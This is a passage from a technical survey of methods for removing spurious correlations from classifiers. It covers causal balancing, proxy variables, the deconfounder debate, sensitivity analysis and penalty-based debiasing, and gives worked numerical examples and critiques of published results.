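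Giving more weight to the apparently conflicting examples does not solve the problem, because even if they got all the weight, 68% of it would still be on examples that are actually aligned. Weighting the apparently conflicting and apparently aligned groups differently can put half the weight on truly conflicting examples only if the error rate is no higher than their true share, here 5%.

One-sided errors do less damage. If the inferred attribute is correct for every aligned example but wrong for 40% of the conflicting ones, 49% of the balanced data is aligned, almost exactly the target. A biased network that has learned something about the birds tends to make this kind of error. However, balancing on its mistakes also gives more weight to birds with unclear shapes, which violates the third assumption.

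In *Controlling for Unobserved Confounds in Classification Using Correlational Constraints*, Landeiro and Culotta (2017) studied measurement error of this kind in text. They used tweets to predict whether a person lived in New York or Los Angeles, with gender as the confounder. A separate classifier, trained on users of known gender, predicted the missing genders. They then applied backdoor adjustment by adding gender to the inputs of a logistic regression and averaging each new user's prediction over both genders.

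Adjusting for the true genders raised the F1 score from 0.79 to 0.85 on test data where gender and location were only weakly associated. The researchers then deliberately mislabeled some of the genders. As the share of wrong labels rose from zero to 20%, the standard deviation of F1 across test sets with different associations grew from 0.028 to 0.062, so the classifier became less robust.

Random errors make the confounder look less closely related to the label than it is, which statisticians call attenuation bias. In the example above, the true correlation between attribute and label is 0.90, but the inferred attribute gives 0.72. Landeiro and Culotta estimate the true correlation r from the observed one, r′:

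r = r′ √(1 + V_e/V_z)

V_e is the variance of the errors, which they estimate on the users of known gender, and V_z is the variance of the predicted values minus V_e. In the example, V_e is 0.09 and V_z is 0.25 − 0.09 = 0.16, so r = 0.72 × 1.25 = 0.90. Their algorithm then switches predicted genders until their correlation with the label matches the estimate, while trying to keep the predictions probable according to the gender classifier.

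Even with the right correlation, balancing works poorly if the algorithm switches the wrong examples. In the example, 9% of the data has to move from "conflicting" to "aligned". Balancing afterwards leaves 55% truly aligned if every switch corrects an error, but 82% if the switches are random. The method therefore needs a reasonably good gender classifier, as the results confirm. The table shows the standard deviation of F1 across test sets, where lower is better.

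| F1 of the gender classifier | No correction | Correlation matching | Dropping uncertain users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.784 | 0.064 | 0.021 | 0.061 |
| 0.645 | 0.071 | 0.054 | 0.101 |
| 0.557 | 0.072 | 0.124 | 0.095 |

The formula also assumes that the errors are unrelated to the label. This is reasonable for a gender classifier trained on other people, but not for a biased image classifier trained on the same labels it is compared with.

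### Why images and labels are not enough

Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, prove that nobody can identify the core feature from images and labels alone. Suppose a digit's shape matches its label 75% of the time and its colour matches 85% of the time, independently of each other. Two explanations fit equally well:

- Shape is the core feature and matches 75% of the time everywhere, while colour matches 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in another.
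- Colour is the core feature and matches 85% of the time everywhere, while shape matches 70% of the time in one environment and 80% in another.

An equal mixture of the two environments gives the same data under both explanations, but a researcher who knows which environment each image came from can see which rate stays constant.

Lin and colleagues built both versions with coloured digits. In the test data, the spurious feature matched the label only 10% of the time. In the table, EIIL is a method that uses a biased network to divide the data into environments. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for features on which the same classifier is best in every environment. It was given the true environments.

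| Test accuracy (%) | Shape is core | Colour is core |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 14.5 | 80.1 |
| LfF | 21.2 | 74.2 |
| EIIL | 67.2 | 17.8 |
| IRM, known environments | 66.4 | 84.7 |

EIIL does well when shape is the core feature and very badly when colour is. According to the paper's theorem, any mixture of environments with a spurious feature has an alternative explanation in which that feature is the core one. Methods that start from a biased network must therefore also assume that whatever the network relies on is spurious. This assumption is easy to accept for ducks and ponds, but only because people already know which of the two defines the class.

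ZIN itself uses an auxiliary variable, such as the time or place of a photograph, to divide the data into environments. Besides some technical assumptions, it needs two conditions:

- Once the core feature is known, no division based on the auxiliary variable helps to predict the label.
- For every spurious feature, some division changes the relation between that feature and the label.

Lin and colleagues prove that these conditions are sufficient when the method selects among separate features, and that it selects the wrong features if either condition is violated. A division computed from the images and labels alone can violate the first condition, so the auxiliary variable must add outside information.

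In a test on CelebA, smiling was the label and gender was the unrecorded spurious attribute. The method's worst-case test accuracy was 47.6% with one auxiliary annotation, the same as with ERM. It rose to 63.5% with four annotations and 67.3% with seven, compared with 75.0% for IRM with recorded gender. One of the seven was "high cheekbones", which a smile probably affects, so the first condition is doubtful here even though the method helped.

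In another experiment, models were trained to predict land cover from satellite data and tested in Africa after training elsewhere. Accuracy was 58.3% with ERM, 66.1% with location as the auxiliary variable and 62.5% with climate. Lin and colleagues attribute the weaker result with climate to a violation of the first condition, since climate directly helps to predict land cover. Checking that condition requires knowing the core feature, so using an auxiliary variable replaces one untestable assumption with another, though often one that is easier to defend.

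### Asking people about the missing variable

*Robustness to Spurious Correlations via Human Annotations* (Srivastava, Hashimoto and Liang, 2020) gets the outside information from people. In one of its examples, a model that predicts heart disease from obesity may fail at a clinic for former smokers, who are often underweight but have a high risk of heart disease. An annotator who sees an underweight patient with heart disease might suggest smoking as an additional reason.

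The method assumes that P(y | x, u) is the same in training and in use, where u is the missing variable. In a causal graph, x and u together must block every path between the label and whatever determines which examples enter the training data. To supply u, annotators write their reasons in ordinary language, and the researchers turn the text into vectors. The reasons need only be plausible draws from P(u | x, y), even if they are not true of each individual, because the finished model uses only x.

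Training minimises the loss on the worst subpopulation that makes up at least a share α of the data. Subpopulations may differ in x and u, but not directly in the label, because otherwise the worst one would consist of the examples the model gets wrong.

Srivastava and colleagues report improvements of 5–10% on digits confounded by rotation and 1.5–5% on New York police stops confounded by location. Their bound on the harm from imperfect annotations grows when similar descriptions stand for very different values of u, when descriptions do not correspond to any real value, and when α is small. Rotation is a favourable case because annotators can see it, whereas they would struggle to tell which website a picture of a duck came from.

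### Proxy variables

A proxy is a recorded variable that reflects U imperfectly. Tsai, Pfohl and colleagues (2024), in *Proxy Methods for Domain Adaptation*, consider hospitals whose patients differ in some unrecorded way that affects both the X-ray X and the diagnosis Y. Items from a patient's clinical history could serve as the proxy W. They assume that only the distribution of U differs between hospitals, and that W is related to X only through U. The method looks for a bridge function h that satisfies the same equation in every hospital:

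P(Y = 1 | x) = Σ_w h(w, x) P(w | x)

For example, suppose that among patients with a certain kind of X-ray, 20% of type 0 and 80% of type 1 have the disease. The proxy is 0 or 1 and matches the type 90% of the time. Type 1 makes up 30% of these patients at the first hospital and 50% at the second. Nobody records the types, but the records show that the proxy is 1 for 34% and 50% of the patients, and that 38% and 50% have the disease. This gives two equations:

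0.66 h₀ + 0.34 h₁ = 0.38

0.50 h₀ + 0.50 h₁ = 0.50

The solution is h₀ = 0.125 and h₁ = 0.875. At a third hospital the proxy is 1 for 66% of such patients, so the predicted rate of disease is 0.34 × 0.125 + 0.66 × 0.875 = 62%. This is the correct rate for a hospital where 70% are of type 1, and calculating it required no diagnoses from that hospital.

The method needs at least as many hospitals as patient types, and at least as many proxy values. Every type at the new hospital must also occur at the earlier ones. The proxy must respond to differences in U, a condition called completeness. If the proxy were unrelated to patient type, it would be 1 equally often at both hospitals, and the equations would have no solution. For a continuous U, no finite number of hospitals is enough in general, although Tsai and colleagues got useful results in experiments with two.

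Rahiminasab, Soumi and colleagues (2026), in *Point-Identification of a Robust Predictor Under Latent Shift with Imperfect Proxies*, relax the completeness assumption. They group together all values of the unobserved confounder U that give the same distribution of the proxy, such as two grades of quality that an inspector cannot tell apart. These groups then only have to occur in sufficiently different proportions across hospitals or other domains. But differences within a group must not change the outcome from one domain to another. They acknowledge that this condition cannot be tested directly.

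Standard proxy methods for treatment effects also require the analyst to know which proxies relate to the treatment and which to the outcome. *Causal Inference with Categorical Unobserved Confounder via Mixture Learning* (Saha, Bates and Shah, 2026) removes this requirement when U has a finite number of values and at least three proxies are independent given U. In data on smoking during pregnancy and birth weight, the method recovered three categories that matched socioeconomic classes. Three features of one photograph would rarely meet the independence condition, because they also share an object, a camera and a viewpoint.

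Proxies also serve a different purpose from balancing. The bridge function requires proxies from a particular hospital to adapt the prediction to the mix of patients there. Balancing aims for a risk-invariant classifier, which does not use the association and requires only the image.

### The deconfounder

Wang and Blei (2018), in *The Blessings of Multiple Causes*, try to infer a confounder from the treatments themselves. They want to estimate how much each actor adds to a film's revenue. Genre affects both casting and revenue, and it also makes certain actors appear together. Their method, the deconfounder, uses this pattern in three steps:

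1. Fit a factor model of the casts, in which a hidden variable Z makes the m treatments independent: P(t₁, …, t_m | z) = P(t₁ | z) × … × P(t_m | z).
2. Estimate Z for each film from its cast.
3. Adjust for this estimate as if it were a recorded confounder.

Researchers can check the factor model against held-out casts, but they cannot check the other main assumption, that no unrecorded variable confounds the effect of just one actor. The approach looks promising for images because they have many features, and a website that affects background, lighting and viewpoint together would leave a similar pattern.

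D'Amour (2019), in *On Multi-Cause Causal Inference with Unobserved Confounding*, shows that the factor model does not determine the effect of a film's cast on its success, whether or not the cast reveals the genre. Suppose first that the cast does not reveal the genre. Action films make up 30% of all films but 50% of those with a certain cast, and half of the films with that cast succeed. If the successes are all action films, giving this cast to every film would produce a success rate of 30%. If none of them are, the rate would be 70%. The data are consistent with any rate from 30% to 70%.

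With enough actors, the cast may reveal the genre with certainty. But then no cast appears in both comedies and action films, so positivity fails. D'Amour proves that, without restrictions on how the outcome depends on the treatments and the confounder, the effect is identified in either situation only if there is no confounding. In a simulation with 15,000 examples, a weak penalty in the fitting procedure could push the estimate almost anywhere in the possible range. After he added two proxies, the penalty barely changed the estimate.

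When the image is the treatment, any confounder a network computes from the image is a function of the treatment, so positivity fails. This happens, for example, when a network adjusts for the grass background in a picture of a cow.

Ogburn and colleagues object to an earlier step because treatments that are independent of each other given Z need not be independent of the potential outcomes given Z. *Counterexamples to "The Blessings of Multiple Causes" by Wang and Blei* (2020) gives an example in which two treatments behave like separate coin flips and a potential outcome is 1 exactly when the two differ. A factor model has no dependence between the treatments to explain, but together they determine the potential outcome, so they are confounded.

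Wang and Blei (2019), in a reply also titled *The Blessings of Multiple Causes*, maintain that the deconfounder's foundations are sound. They say the treatments must determine the substitute confounder exactly, which becomes realistic as the number of treatments grows. In *Towards Clarifying the Theory of the Deconfounder*, Wang and Blei (2020) add a refined assumption suggested by Imai and Jiang and show that the counterexamples violate the method's requirements. They also call the method "not a turnkey solution to causal inference".

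Ogburn and colleagues accepted in an update that the new assumptions are enough to control confounding, but they argue that under those assumptions the original theorems refer to impossible events, much like asking for the average outcome when T = 1 and T² = 10. Wang and Blei say that a substitute determined by the treatments violates overlap for the full set of treatments, and that their theorems therefore need further technical assumptions. D'Amour's objection thus still applies to the effect of all treatments at once. Narrower effects may still be identifiable. For example, *Multiple Causes* (2019) proposes using some treatments as proxies when estimating the effects of others.

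Recent work mostly accepts these limits. Raykov, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Shrinkage priors for Bayesian Substitute Confounders*, note that a flexible factor model can fit the treatments well and still ruin the adjustment, because its hidden variable encodes nearly the whole list of treatments. They favour simple models whose factors each involve several treatments. Where overlap remains weak, they estimate only effects that avoid the poorly supported combinations. *Spatiotemporal Proximal Causal Inference under Hidden Confounding and Interference* (2026) still describes deconfounder methods as generally lacking identification guarantees without parametric assumptions. Image features are an especially difficult case because neural networks are highly flexible.

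### Sensitivity analysis

D'Amour's published *Comment* (2019) on the deconfounder sees more promise in sensitivity analysis, which asks how strong an unrecorded confounder would have to be to change a conclusion. Statisticians have done this since the 1950s. One modern version is the E-value of VanderWeele and Ding. For a risk ratio R above 1 it is

R + √(R(R − 1))

In the kidney stone data, the adjusted success rates of 83.3% and 77.9% have a ratio of 1.07, which gives an E-value of 1.34. If, among patients with stones of the same size, experienced surgeons were 1.34 times as common in open surgery and 1.34 times as likely to succeed, that could be enough to explain the whole advantage of open surgery.

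The debiasing experiments on Waterbirds, CelebA and chest X-rays usually measure accuracy after a known association changes. They test robustness to a recorded attribute, but not how strong an unrecorded one would have to be to undo the result. Worst-case training such as that of Srivastava and colleagues comes closer to addressing this because the parameter α limits how far the population may shift, but the researcher still has to choose α.

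The same reasoning can be applied to errors in an inferred attribute. Suppose a classifier is right on 98% of the aligned test images and on 80% of those that appear conflicting, and that the test set has the same proportions as the training set in the earlier example. With an error rate of 10%, 67.9% of the apparently conflicting images are really aligned. If the misread images are otherwise typical, accuracy on the truly conflicting ones is

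(0.80 − 0.679 × 0.98) / 0.321 = 42%

It is 62% with an error rate of 5% and 77% with an error rate of 1%. A reported worst-group accuracy of 80% on inferred groups therefore means little unless the researchers also estimate how often the inferred attribute is wrong.

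## When balanced data still leaves the classifier biased

A classifier trained on balanced data can stay biased even when the spurious attribute S is recorded without error. Makar and colleagues proved that joint balancing yields the right classifier under one anti-causal graph. *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, by Jessica Schrouff and colleagues at Google DeepMind, also covers other graphs and gives conditions under which balancing is enough.

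### Three parts of an image

Schrouff and colleagues divide an image into three parts, which nobody records separately:

- the core feature C, which has a causal connection with the label Y but not with S, such as a bear's shape
- X_S, which has a causal connection with S but not with Y, such as the snow behind the bear
- X_YS, which has a causal connection with both, such as the colour of the bear's fur if it depends on the surroundings

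Like Makar and colleagues, they consider a family of distributions that differ only in P(S | Y). One member is the jointly balanced distribution, Q. The best classifier for Q is risk-invariant if two conditions hold:

- Within each class, C is independent of S.
- Under Q, the rest of the image adds nothing to C for predicting the label, so E_Q[Y | X] = E_Q[Y | C].

The first condition keeps P(C | Y) the same throughout the family, and the second makes the classifier's output depend only on C, so the expected loss cannot change.

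The proof also concludes that this classifier is optimal for every distribution in the family. Taken literally, that is too strong, because a classifier that uses S can do better on distributions where Y and S are closely associated. It does follow that no other classifier has a lower worst-case loss over the family, because Q belongs to the family and every other classifier has at least as high a loss on Q.

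A corollary restates the conditions for the original data. X_S and X_YS must together be independent of Y and C given S, and C must be independent of S within each class. Researchers can't test these conditions on photographs, but they can check them in a causal graph if they have one. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so balancing may still work when they don't hold.

Balancing the classes alone is not enough, and can even make S less balanced. Suppose a quarter of the images are positive, and S = 1 for all of the positive images and a third of the negative ones. Half of all the images then have S = 1. After the researcher makes the two classes equal in size, two thirds of the images have S = 1.

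### Four test cases

In the first test, which is anti-causal, networks had to tell whether an MNIST digit was below 5, with 2% of the labels wrong. Red or blue noise covered the top of each image, red for 95% of one class and 10% of the other, so colour alone gave the right label about 92.5% of the time. The other three tests change the causal graph. In the table, the gap is the difference in average prediction between the two values of S within a class, averaged over the classes.

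| Training data | Accuracy on similar data (%) | Accuracy without the association (%) | Worst group (%) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, original | 93.7 | 71.7 | 38.0 | 0.54 |
| Digits, balanced | 87.1 | 88.0 | 83.6 | 0.02 |
| Reviews, only classes balanced | 65.8 | 55.8 | 9.2 | 0.54 |
| Reviews, jointly balanced | 57.4 | 58.3 | 39.9 | 0.06 |
| Digits with a second hidden factor, balanced | 76.9 | 64.7 | 55.5 | 0.09 |
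| Digits with a mixed feature, balanced | 90.3 | 67.2 | 0.0 | 0.55 |

Balancing worked well on the plain digits, where both conditions hold. A simple classifier could recover the noise colour from the network's internal features 99.6% of the time before balancing and 48.6% afterwards, which is no better than chance.

The second test is causal. A language model predicted whether readers had marked an Amazon review as helpful, which they decide after reading it. Common words such as "the" carried one of two meaningless endings, and a hidden variable influenced both the endings and the labels:

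C → Y ← U → S

Y is a collider here, so C and S are dependent within each class and the first condition fails. Joint balancing raised worst-group accuracy by 31 points but lowered accuracy on the training distribution by 8. Schrouff and colleagues call this a high cost. However, some of the class-balanced model's 65.8% accuracy came from the endings, and it was 2.5 points behind the jointly balanced model once the association was gone. Their experiments with penalties, described below, are better evidence that balancing loses useful information in this task.

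In the third test, each image also had a green cross to the left or right of the digit, and the cross's position was associated with the label. The researchers balanced the data only for the label and the noise colour. On test images without any association, accuracy was 64.7%, compared with 88.0% for the plain digits. At the stated rates, predicting from the cross's position alone would be correct for 85% of the original images, yet the network reached only 76.9% on balanced data. Either balancing weakened this association or the network was poorly trained, so the size of the failure is uncertain.

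In the last experiment, the noise in the training images was blue if Y, S or both were 1, and red otherwise, so red noise never appeared on a digit of class 1. In the test images, the colour depended on S alone, so half the digits of class 1 had red noise, and the network apparently got all of them wrong. This experiment is harsher than the theory requires because it changes how Y and S produce an image, whereas in the theory only how often they occur together changes.

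### Independent labels and attributes that the image links

A smaller, theoretical example shows how a mixed feature can bias a classifier. Let Y and S be independent coin flips, and let the image be a single pixel that lights up if either is 1. This has the same structure as the clinic that sees everyone with an ear or throat infection. A lit pixel leaves three equally likely combinations of Y and S, two of which have Y = 1, so the best prediction is a 2/3 probability that Y = 1. A dark pixel means that Y = 0, so the prediction is 0. When S = 1, the pixel is always lit and the average prediction is 2/3. When S = 0, the pixel is lit half the time and the average is 1/3, even though the data are balanced.

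The loss also varies. A classifier that answers 1 whenever the pixel is lit is wrong exactly when Y = 0 and S = 1. That happens for a quarter of the examples in the balanced data, but for half if S is always 1 in class 0.

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations*, had already described this problem. In one of their examples the label y is a number with variance 1, the attribute s averages ay, and the input has two features:

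x₁ = y − s + noise, x₂ = y + s + noise

The covariance of x₂ with y is 1 + a, which is positive when y and s are independent (a = 0) but negative when a = −2. A model trained on balanced data that learned to use x₂ could therefore do worse than guessing on data where a = −2. The sum x₁ + x₂ is 2y plus noise for any value of a.

They therefore look for a representation r(X) such that, in balanced data, S adds no information about the label Y once r(X) is known. They prove that a classifier based on such a representation never does worse than predicting from the class proportions. Among these representations, one that carries the most information about Y is best for every distribution in the family.

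Their method, nuisance-randomised distillation (NuRD), has two steps:

1. Balance the data, either with joint-balancing weights or with images from a generative model. To compute the weights, a network estimates P(y | s).
2. Train the classifier on the balanced data with a penalty on the mutual information between S and the pair (Y, r(X)).

Because a network estimates the probabilities, S can be a whole region of the image. For Waterbirds, the researchers used the outer border, about 23% of the picture, and did not have to label the backgrounds. They trained with a 90% association between bird type and background and reversed it in the test. The table gives the results for the weighted version.

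| Test accuracy (%) | ERM | NuRD | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 10 | 75 | 75, the maximum without colour |
| Waterbirds | 66 | 83 | 90, training without the association |
| Pneumonia in chest X-rays | 37 | 61 | |

The gains are large, but the main experiments compare NuRD only with ERM, so they do not show how much the penalty improves on using the weights alone.

The penalty also turns out to be stricter than the theory behind it. By the chain rule for mutual information,

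I((Y, r(X)); S) = I(Y; S) + I(r(X); S | Y)

Balancing makes the first term on the right zero, which leaves a penalty on any dependence between the features and S within a class. Puli and colleagues object to methods that prevent predictions from varying with S, because such variation can be useful. For example, if one X-ray scanner produces blurrier images, a good classifier should be less certain about them. Their theory allows this variation, but the penalty they use in practice discourages it.

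### Balancing is not the same as deleting an arrow

In the kidney stone data, weighting had the same effect as removing the arrow from stone size to treatment. Schrouff and colleagues prove that joint balancing is not, in general, equivalent to cutting the link between Y and S and leaving everything else unchanged.

The causal graph for the reviews shows why. In a hypothetical set of 400 examples, C and S are independent and, for simplicity, S records U exactly. The chance that the label Y is 1 is 90% if C and S are both 1, 50% if only one of them is, and 10% if neither is. Joint balancing then gives a weight of 0.71 to examples with Y = S and 1.67 to the rest.

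| C | S | Examples | With label 1 | Weighted examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100 | 90 | 81 |
| 0 | 1 | 100 | 50 | 119 |
| 1 | 0 | 100 | 50 | 119 |
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 10 | 81 |

Y and S are now independent, but C and S no longer are. Before weighting, C was 1 in 50% of examples for either value of S. Now it is 1 in 40% of the weighted examples with S = 1 and in 60% of those with S = 0. The chance of label 1 when C = 1 has also risen, from 70% to 74%. Actually cutting the link between U and S would not have changed any of these percentages. The weights depend on Y, which in this graph is an effect of C, so they distort the data much as selection on a collider does. In a simulation by Schrouff and colleagues, balancing likewise left no detectable dependence between Y and S (p = 0.34) but created a clear one between C and S (p < 0.0001).

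Of the four graphs offered as counterexamples, three are causal and one is anti-causal. The anti-causal one does not work. In that graph, U affects the image only through Y and S, so the balanced distribution P(Y) P(S) P(X | Y, S) is the same one that deleting the link between Y and S would give. The proposition needs only one valid counterexample, but for image tasks that fit the anti-causal graph, balancing is still equivalent to deleting that link.

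### Penalties on balanced data

When balancing leaves some bias, an obvious next step is to add a penalty on the dependence between the predictions and S. Veitch and colleagues derive their two independence conditions, one for each causal direction, from a stricter requirement. Write X(s) for the input as it would have been if S had been s. A classifier f is counterfactually invariant if

f(X(s)) = f(X(s′)) for all s and s′

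Nobody observes the same input under both values of S, so a penalty can only enforce independence between the predictions and S, within each class for anti-causal tasks and overall for confounded causal tasks. This independence does not guarantee invariance, because changes in individual predictions can cancel out across a group.

In their experiments with product reviews, the researchers added an artificial marker to "the" and "a" in an anti-causal task. Swapping the marker changed the predicted label for 1.4% of reviews with the within-class penalty. The best result with the overall penalty, the wrong one for this task, was 2.8%, with lower accuracy. When they instead swapped positive and negative adjectives in real reviews, the overall penalty made the anti-causal model more sensitive to the swap than no penalty did.

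Balancing the data can make a previously suitable penalty unsuitable. In the original helpfulness data, C is independent of S, so a model can use all of C and still satisfy the overall penalty. After balancing, C is associated with S, as in the table of 400 examples, and the same penalty discourages the model from using C. Schrouff and colleagues observed this in practice. On the original data, medium and strong penalties kept accuracy almost constant as the association changed. On balanced data, medium penalties made accuracy vary more, and accuracy was generally lower at the same penalty strength.

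For the digits, the researchers combined balancing with the within-class penalty. Adding the penalty made little difference in the plain case, where balancing already worked, but greatly improved worst-group accuracy with the mixed feature. With the green cross, it reduced worst-group accuracy to chance level. The researchers suspect that the network came to rely entirely on the cross.

*DISCO* (Kavak, Wolf and Wachinger, 2026) applies a within-class penalty to the conditional distance correlation between predictions and S. Distance correlation measures whether examples that are far apart in one variable also tend to be far apart in the other, and the conditional version does this among examples with similar labels. The penalty works for continuous attributes, such as the amount of tissue in a microscope image, and for several attributes at once. Computing it exactly used to need memory proportional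 to the cube of the batch size, and their version sDISCO reduces this to the square.

They prove that, in an anti-causal model with every spurious attribute recorded, independence within each class removes all influence of Y on the prediction except through the stable path. The data must also include some bias-conflicting examples. They answer Puli and colleagues' objection by arguing that a prediction depending on S is not stable when S changes, and they accept the loss of information.

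On Waterbirds, sDISCO raised accuracy averaged over the two classes from 73.0% to 87.4%. Another within-class penalty, CIRCE, reached 89.4%, and training on data without the spurious association gave 90.8%. On a dataset of faces where the spurious attribute was the direction of the light, the better of the two DISCO versions raised accuracy from 60.7% to 80.4%, far below the 97.6% of a network trained on unbiased data. The main comparison includes group DRO but not plain joint balancing, so we can't tell from it whether the penalty is better than the balancing weights. In a test with two spurious attributes, a penalty on only one of them reduced the network's sensitivity to both but did not remove it.

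### A diagnosis for CelebA

The causal graph of a real dataset is usually unknown, so Schrouff and colleagues ran experiments to find out why balancing falls short on CelebA. The task was again to detect blond hair, with perceived gender as S. They assumed that the task is anti-causal and considered three explanations: poor features in the network, a mixed feature in the images, and another confounder. They tested all the networks on balanced data.

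| Training | Accuracy (%) | Worst group (%) | Gender recovered from features (%) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 79.1 | 31.4 | 86.8 | 0.243 |
| Balanced data | 83.9 | 67.4 | 70.9 | 0.125 |
| Balanced data, pre-trained network | 87.4 | 72.6 | 74.0 | 0.111 |
| Original data, within-class penalty | 81.3 | 14.6 | 63.0 | 0.001 |

Balancing more than doubled worst-group accuracy but left it 16 points below the average. If poor features caused this gap, pre-training on ImageNet should have narrowed it. Pre-training improved accuracy but hardly changed the gap, so the researchers looked for another explanation. If a mixed feature were the cause, the penalty should have improved worst-group accuracy, as it did for the digits. Worst-group accuracy instead fell to 14.6%, which the researchers take as a sign of another confounder.

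The last step is doubtful. A gap of 0.001 means that men and women with the same hair colour received nearly the same predictions on average. If the network was right for only 15% of one group, it probably did about as badly on people of the other sex with that hair colour. A network that gives almost everyone the same answer would produce these figures, and a constant answer satisfies the penalty perfectly. The result could come from too strong a penalty, without a further confounder. The result also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 17 points.

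The researchers also did not find a likely confounder among the 39 other attributes recorded in CelebA. They suggest that several small effects might add up, or that the confounder was never recorded. The experiments make poor features a less likely explanation for the remaining bias, but they cannot identify its cause. They also require a record of S.

In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) consider causal frameworks difficult to apply in practice, and measure how far apart two subgroups lie in the features of a pre-trained network. They varied each subgroup's share of the training data from 0 to 100%. A chest X-ray model did equally well on older patients whether or not its training data included any, while a skin lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on images from a source it had not been trained on. Models tended to be more sensitive to a subgroup's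 share when the features separated the subgroups more. Measuring this separation requires no causal graph, but the experiments changed each subgroup's share without changing its association with the label, so they do not show whether the measurement can predict when joint balancing will fail.

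## Where the comparison with treatment effects breaks down

A confounded study gives the wrong answer however many patients take part. As long as doctors reserve open surgery for large stones, for example, adding more records will not correct the raw success rates. For many image datasets, a classifier trained on biased photographs has a different kind of problem, although debiasing researchers imply that it is the same when they borrow the language of treatment effects.

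### What there is to estimate

Suppose the core feature C fixes the label Y, as a bird's body fixes whether "waterbird" is correct. Setting C to a value and merely observing that value then lead to the same label:

P(Y | do(C = c)) = P(Y | C = c)

A hidden common cause U can still link birds to backgrounds, but it does not distort the effect of C on Y, so there is nothing to adjust for. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, call such problems perception tasks and give Waterbirds and CelebA as examples. In a perception task, the best prediction from the whole image depends only on C, however strongly the background is associated with the label. Ordinary training therefore has the right objective. If the network fails to learn this prediction, the reason is which features it learns from a finite sample, a problem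 that has no counterpart in the kidney stone study.

Backgrounds affect a network's prediction Ŷ, and people who debias classifiers want to remove that effect. Defenders of the comparison can reply that Ŷ should therefore be the outcome, as Reddy and colleagues propose. But measuring the effect requires no backdoor adjustment, since a researcher can paste the same bird onto two backgrounds and run the network on both pictures. Statisticians adjust for covariates because they cannot give the same patient both treatments under the same conditions.

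### Studies that do estimate effects

Some machine learning studies use the treatment-effects framework for its original purpose. Kumar, Deshpande and Sharma (2023), in *Causal Effect Regularization*, take each recorded attribute of the input as a treatment and the label as the outcome. They estimate every attribute's effect on the label, then train the classifier with the penalty

Σ_a E[(f(x) − f(x′) − TE_a)²]

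where x′ is the input x with attribute a changed, and TE_a is the estimated effect of that change. An attribute with no effect on the label should then have no effect on the prediction, while a relevant one keeps its influence.

Whether the data determine these effects depends on the causal graph. If annotators work only from the finished picture, then

P(Y | do(a)) = Σ_x P(Y | x) P(x | do(a))

and edited pictures can supply the last factor. If the dataset records every attribute that affects the label, ordinary data are enough. The effect is not identified in a third graph, where unrecorded attributes also affect the label. Since the graph is usually unknown, Kumar and colleagues simply adjust for the whole input, which often reveals the attribute, so positivity fails here too.

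They argue that the estimates can be rough. For a linear classifier with separate features for each attribute, they prove that only the ranking of the effects has to be right. The penalty on a feature is proportional to 1/|TE_a|, so the penalty for using an attribute with an estimated effect of 0.05 is ten times that for one with 0.5.

Text classification shows why the target should not always be zero. A film review that contains "8/10" is usually positive. Many researchers would call the rating a spurious feature, but it helps when the rest of the review is ambiguous. In *Controlling Learned Effects to Reduce Spurious Correlations in Text Classifiers*, Bansal and Sharma (2023) take the rating as the treatment, the rest of the text as the covariates and the writer's intent as the hidden confounder. They train the classifier to respond to the rating as strongly as the label does. Their main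 difficulty is overlap, because a word like "kill" almost never occurs in a text about a happy event. They therefore learn the weights directly instead of estimating propensity scores, much as Kallus recommends.

Fotouhi, Bahadori and colleagues (2024), in *Removing Spurious Correlation from Neural Network Interpretations*, ask which parts of a language model are responsible for toxic answers. The prompt is the treatment, the answer's toxicity is the outcome, and the model's internal units are mediators. The conversation topic is the confounder because it influences both the questions people ask and how toxic the answers are. They use balancing weights to estimate how much of the prompt's effect passes through each block of units. After they adjusted for topic, responsibility for toxic answers was spread over more blocks in both models they tested, Bloomz and Phi-3-mini.

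This result is preliminary. The researchers defined the topics by sorting the prompts into three clusters, so each prompt determines its topic and positivity fails in the strict sense. The clusters also have similar rates of toxic answers, from 6.6% to 8.7% for Bloomz and from 4.8% to 5.9% for Phi-3-mini, so topic can cause little confounding. The study still has a treatment and an effect to estimate, whereas jointly balancing a training set doesn't estimate any effect.

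### Balancing across the outcome

Statisticians balance covariates across treatment groups. If the core feature C is the treatment, this means balancing backgrounds across values of C. Methods for debiasing classifiers usually balance backgrounds across values of the label Y, the outcome, because nobody has recorded C. The difference matters when labels contain errors.

Suppose C is 0 or 1 equally often, S matches C 90% of the time, and a quarter of the labels are wrong regardless of the background. The table covers 1,000 examples with C = 1. The counts for C = 0 are the same with 0 and 1 swapped. Balancing across Y gives a weight of 0.71 to examples where S matches the label and 1.67 to the others. Balancing across C gives a weight of 0.56 to examples where S matches C and 5 to the others.

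| Examples with C = 1 | Original | S balanced across Y | S balanced across C |
|---|---|---|---|
| S = 1, Y = 1 | 675 | 482 | 375 |
| S = 1, Y = 0 | 225 | 375 | 125 |
| S = 0, Y = 1 | 75 | 125 | 375 |
| S = 0, Y = 0 | 25 | 18 | 125 |
| Share where S matches C | 90% | 86% | 50% |
| P(Y = 1 \| C = 1, S = 1) | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| P(Y = 1 \| C = 1, S = 0) | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.75 |

Balancing across the label makes the background S independent of Y but barely weakens the link between S and C. It also changes the best prediction. In the original data, S does not improve a prediction made from C, but in the balanced data the ideal classifier has to use S as well, and it is less confident when the background is the usual one. The weights introduce this dependence on S through the same collider mechanism as in the helpfulness reviews.

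Balancing across C avoids this. It makes S independent of both C and Y, and the best prediction stays at 0.75 for either background. However, it reduces the effective sample size to 36% of the original, compared with 84% for balancing across Y. It also requires a record of C, and with that record the classifier could be trained on C directly.

The best reply is that the labels in many image datasets are nearly perfect, so balancing across Y is almost the same as balancing across C. CCDB relies on this when it uses the label as a proxy for the core feature. If the labels have no errors, the two kinds of balancing are identical. If 1% of labels are wrong in the same example, S matches C in 54% of the weighted data, close to the ideal 50%. But a label is still less likely to be correct on the usual background (0.92) than on the unusual one (0.999).

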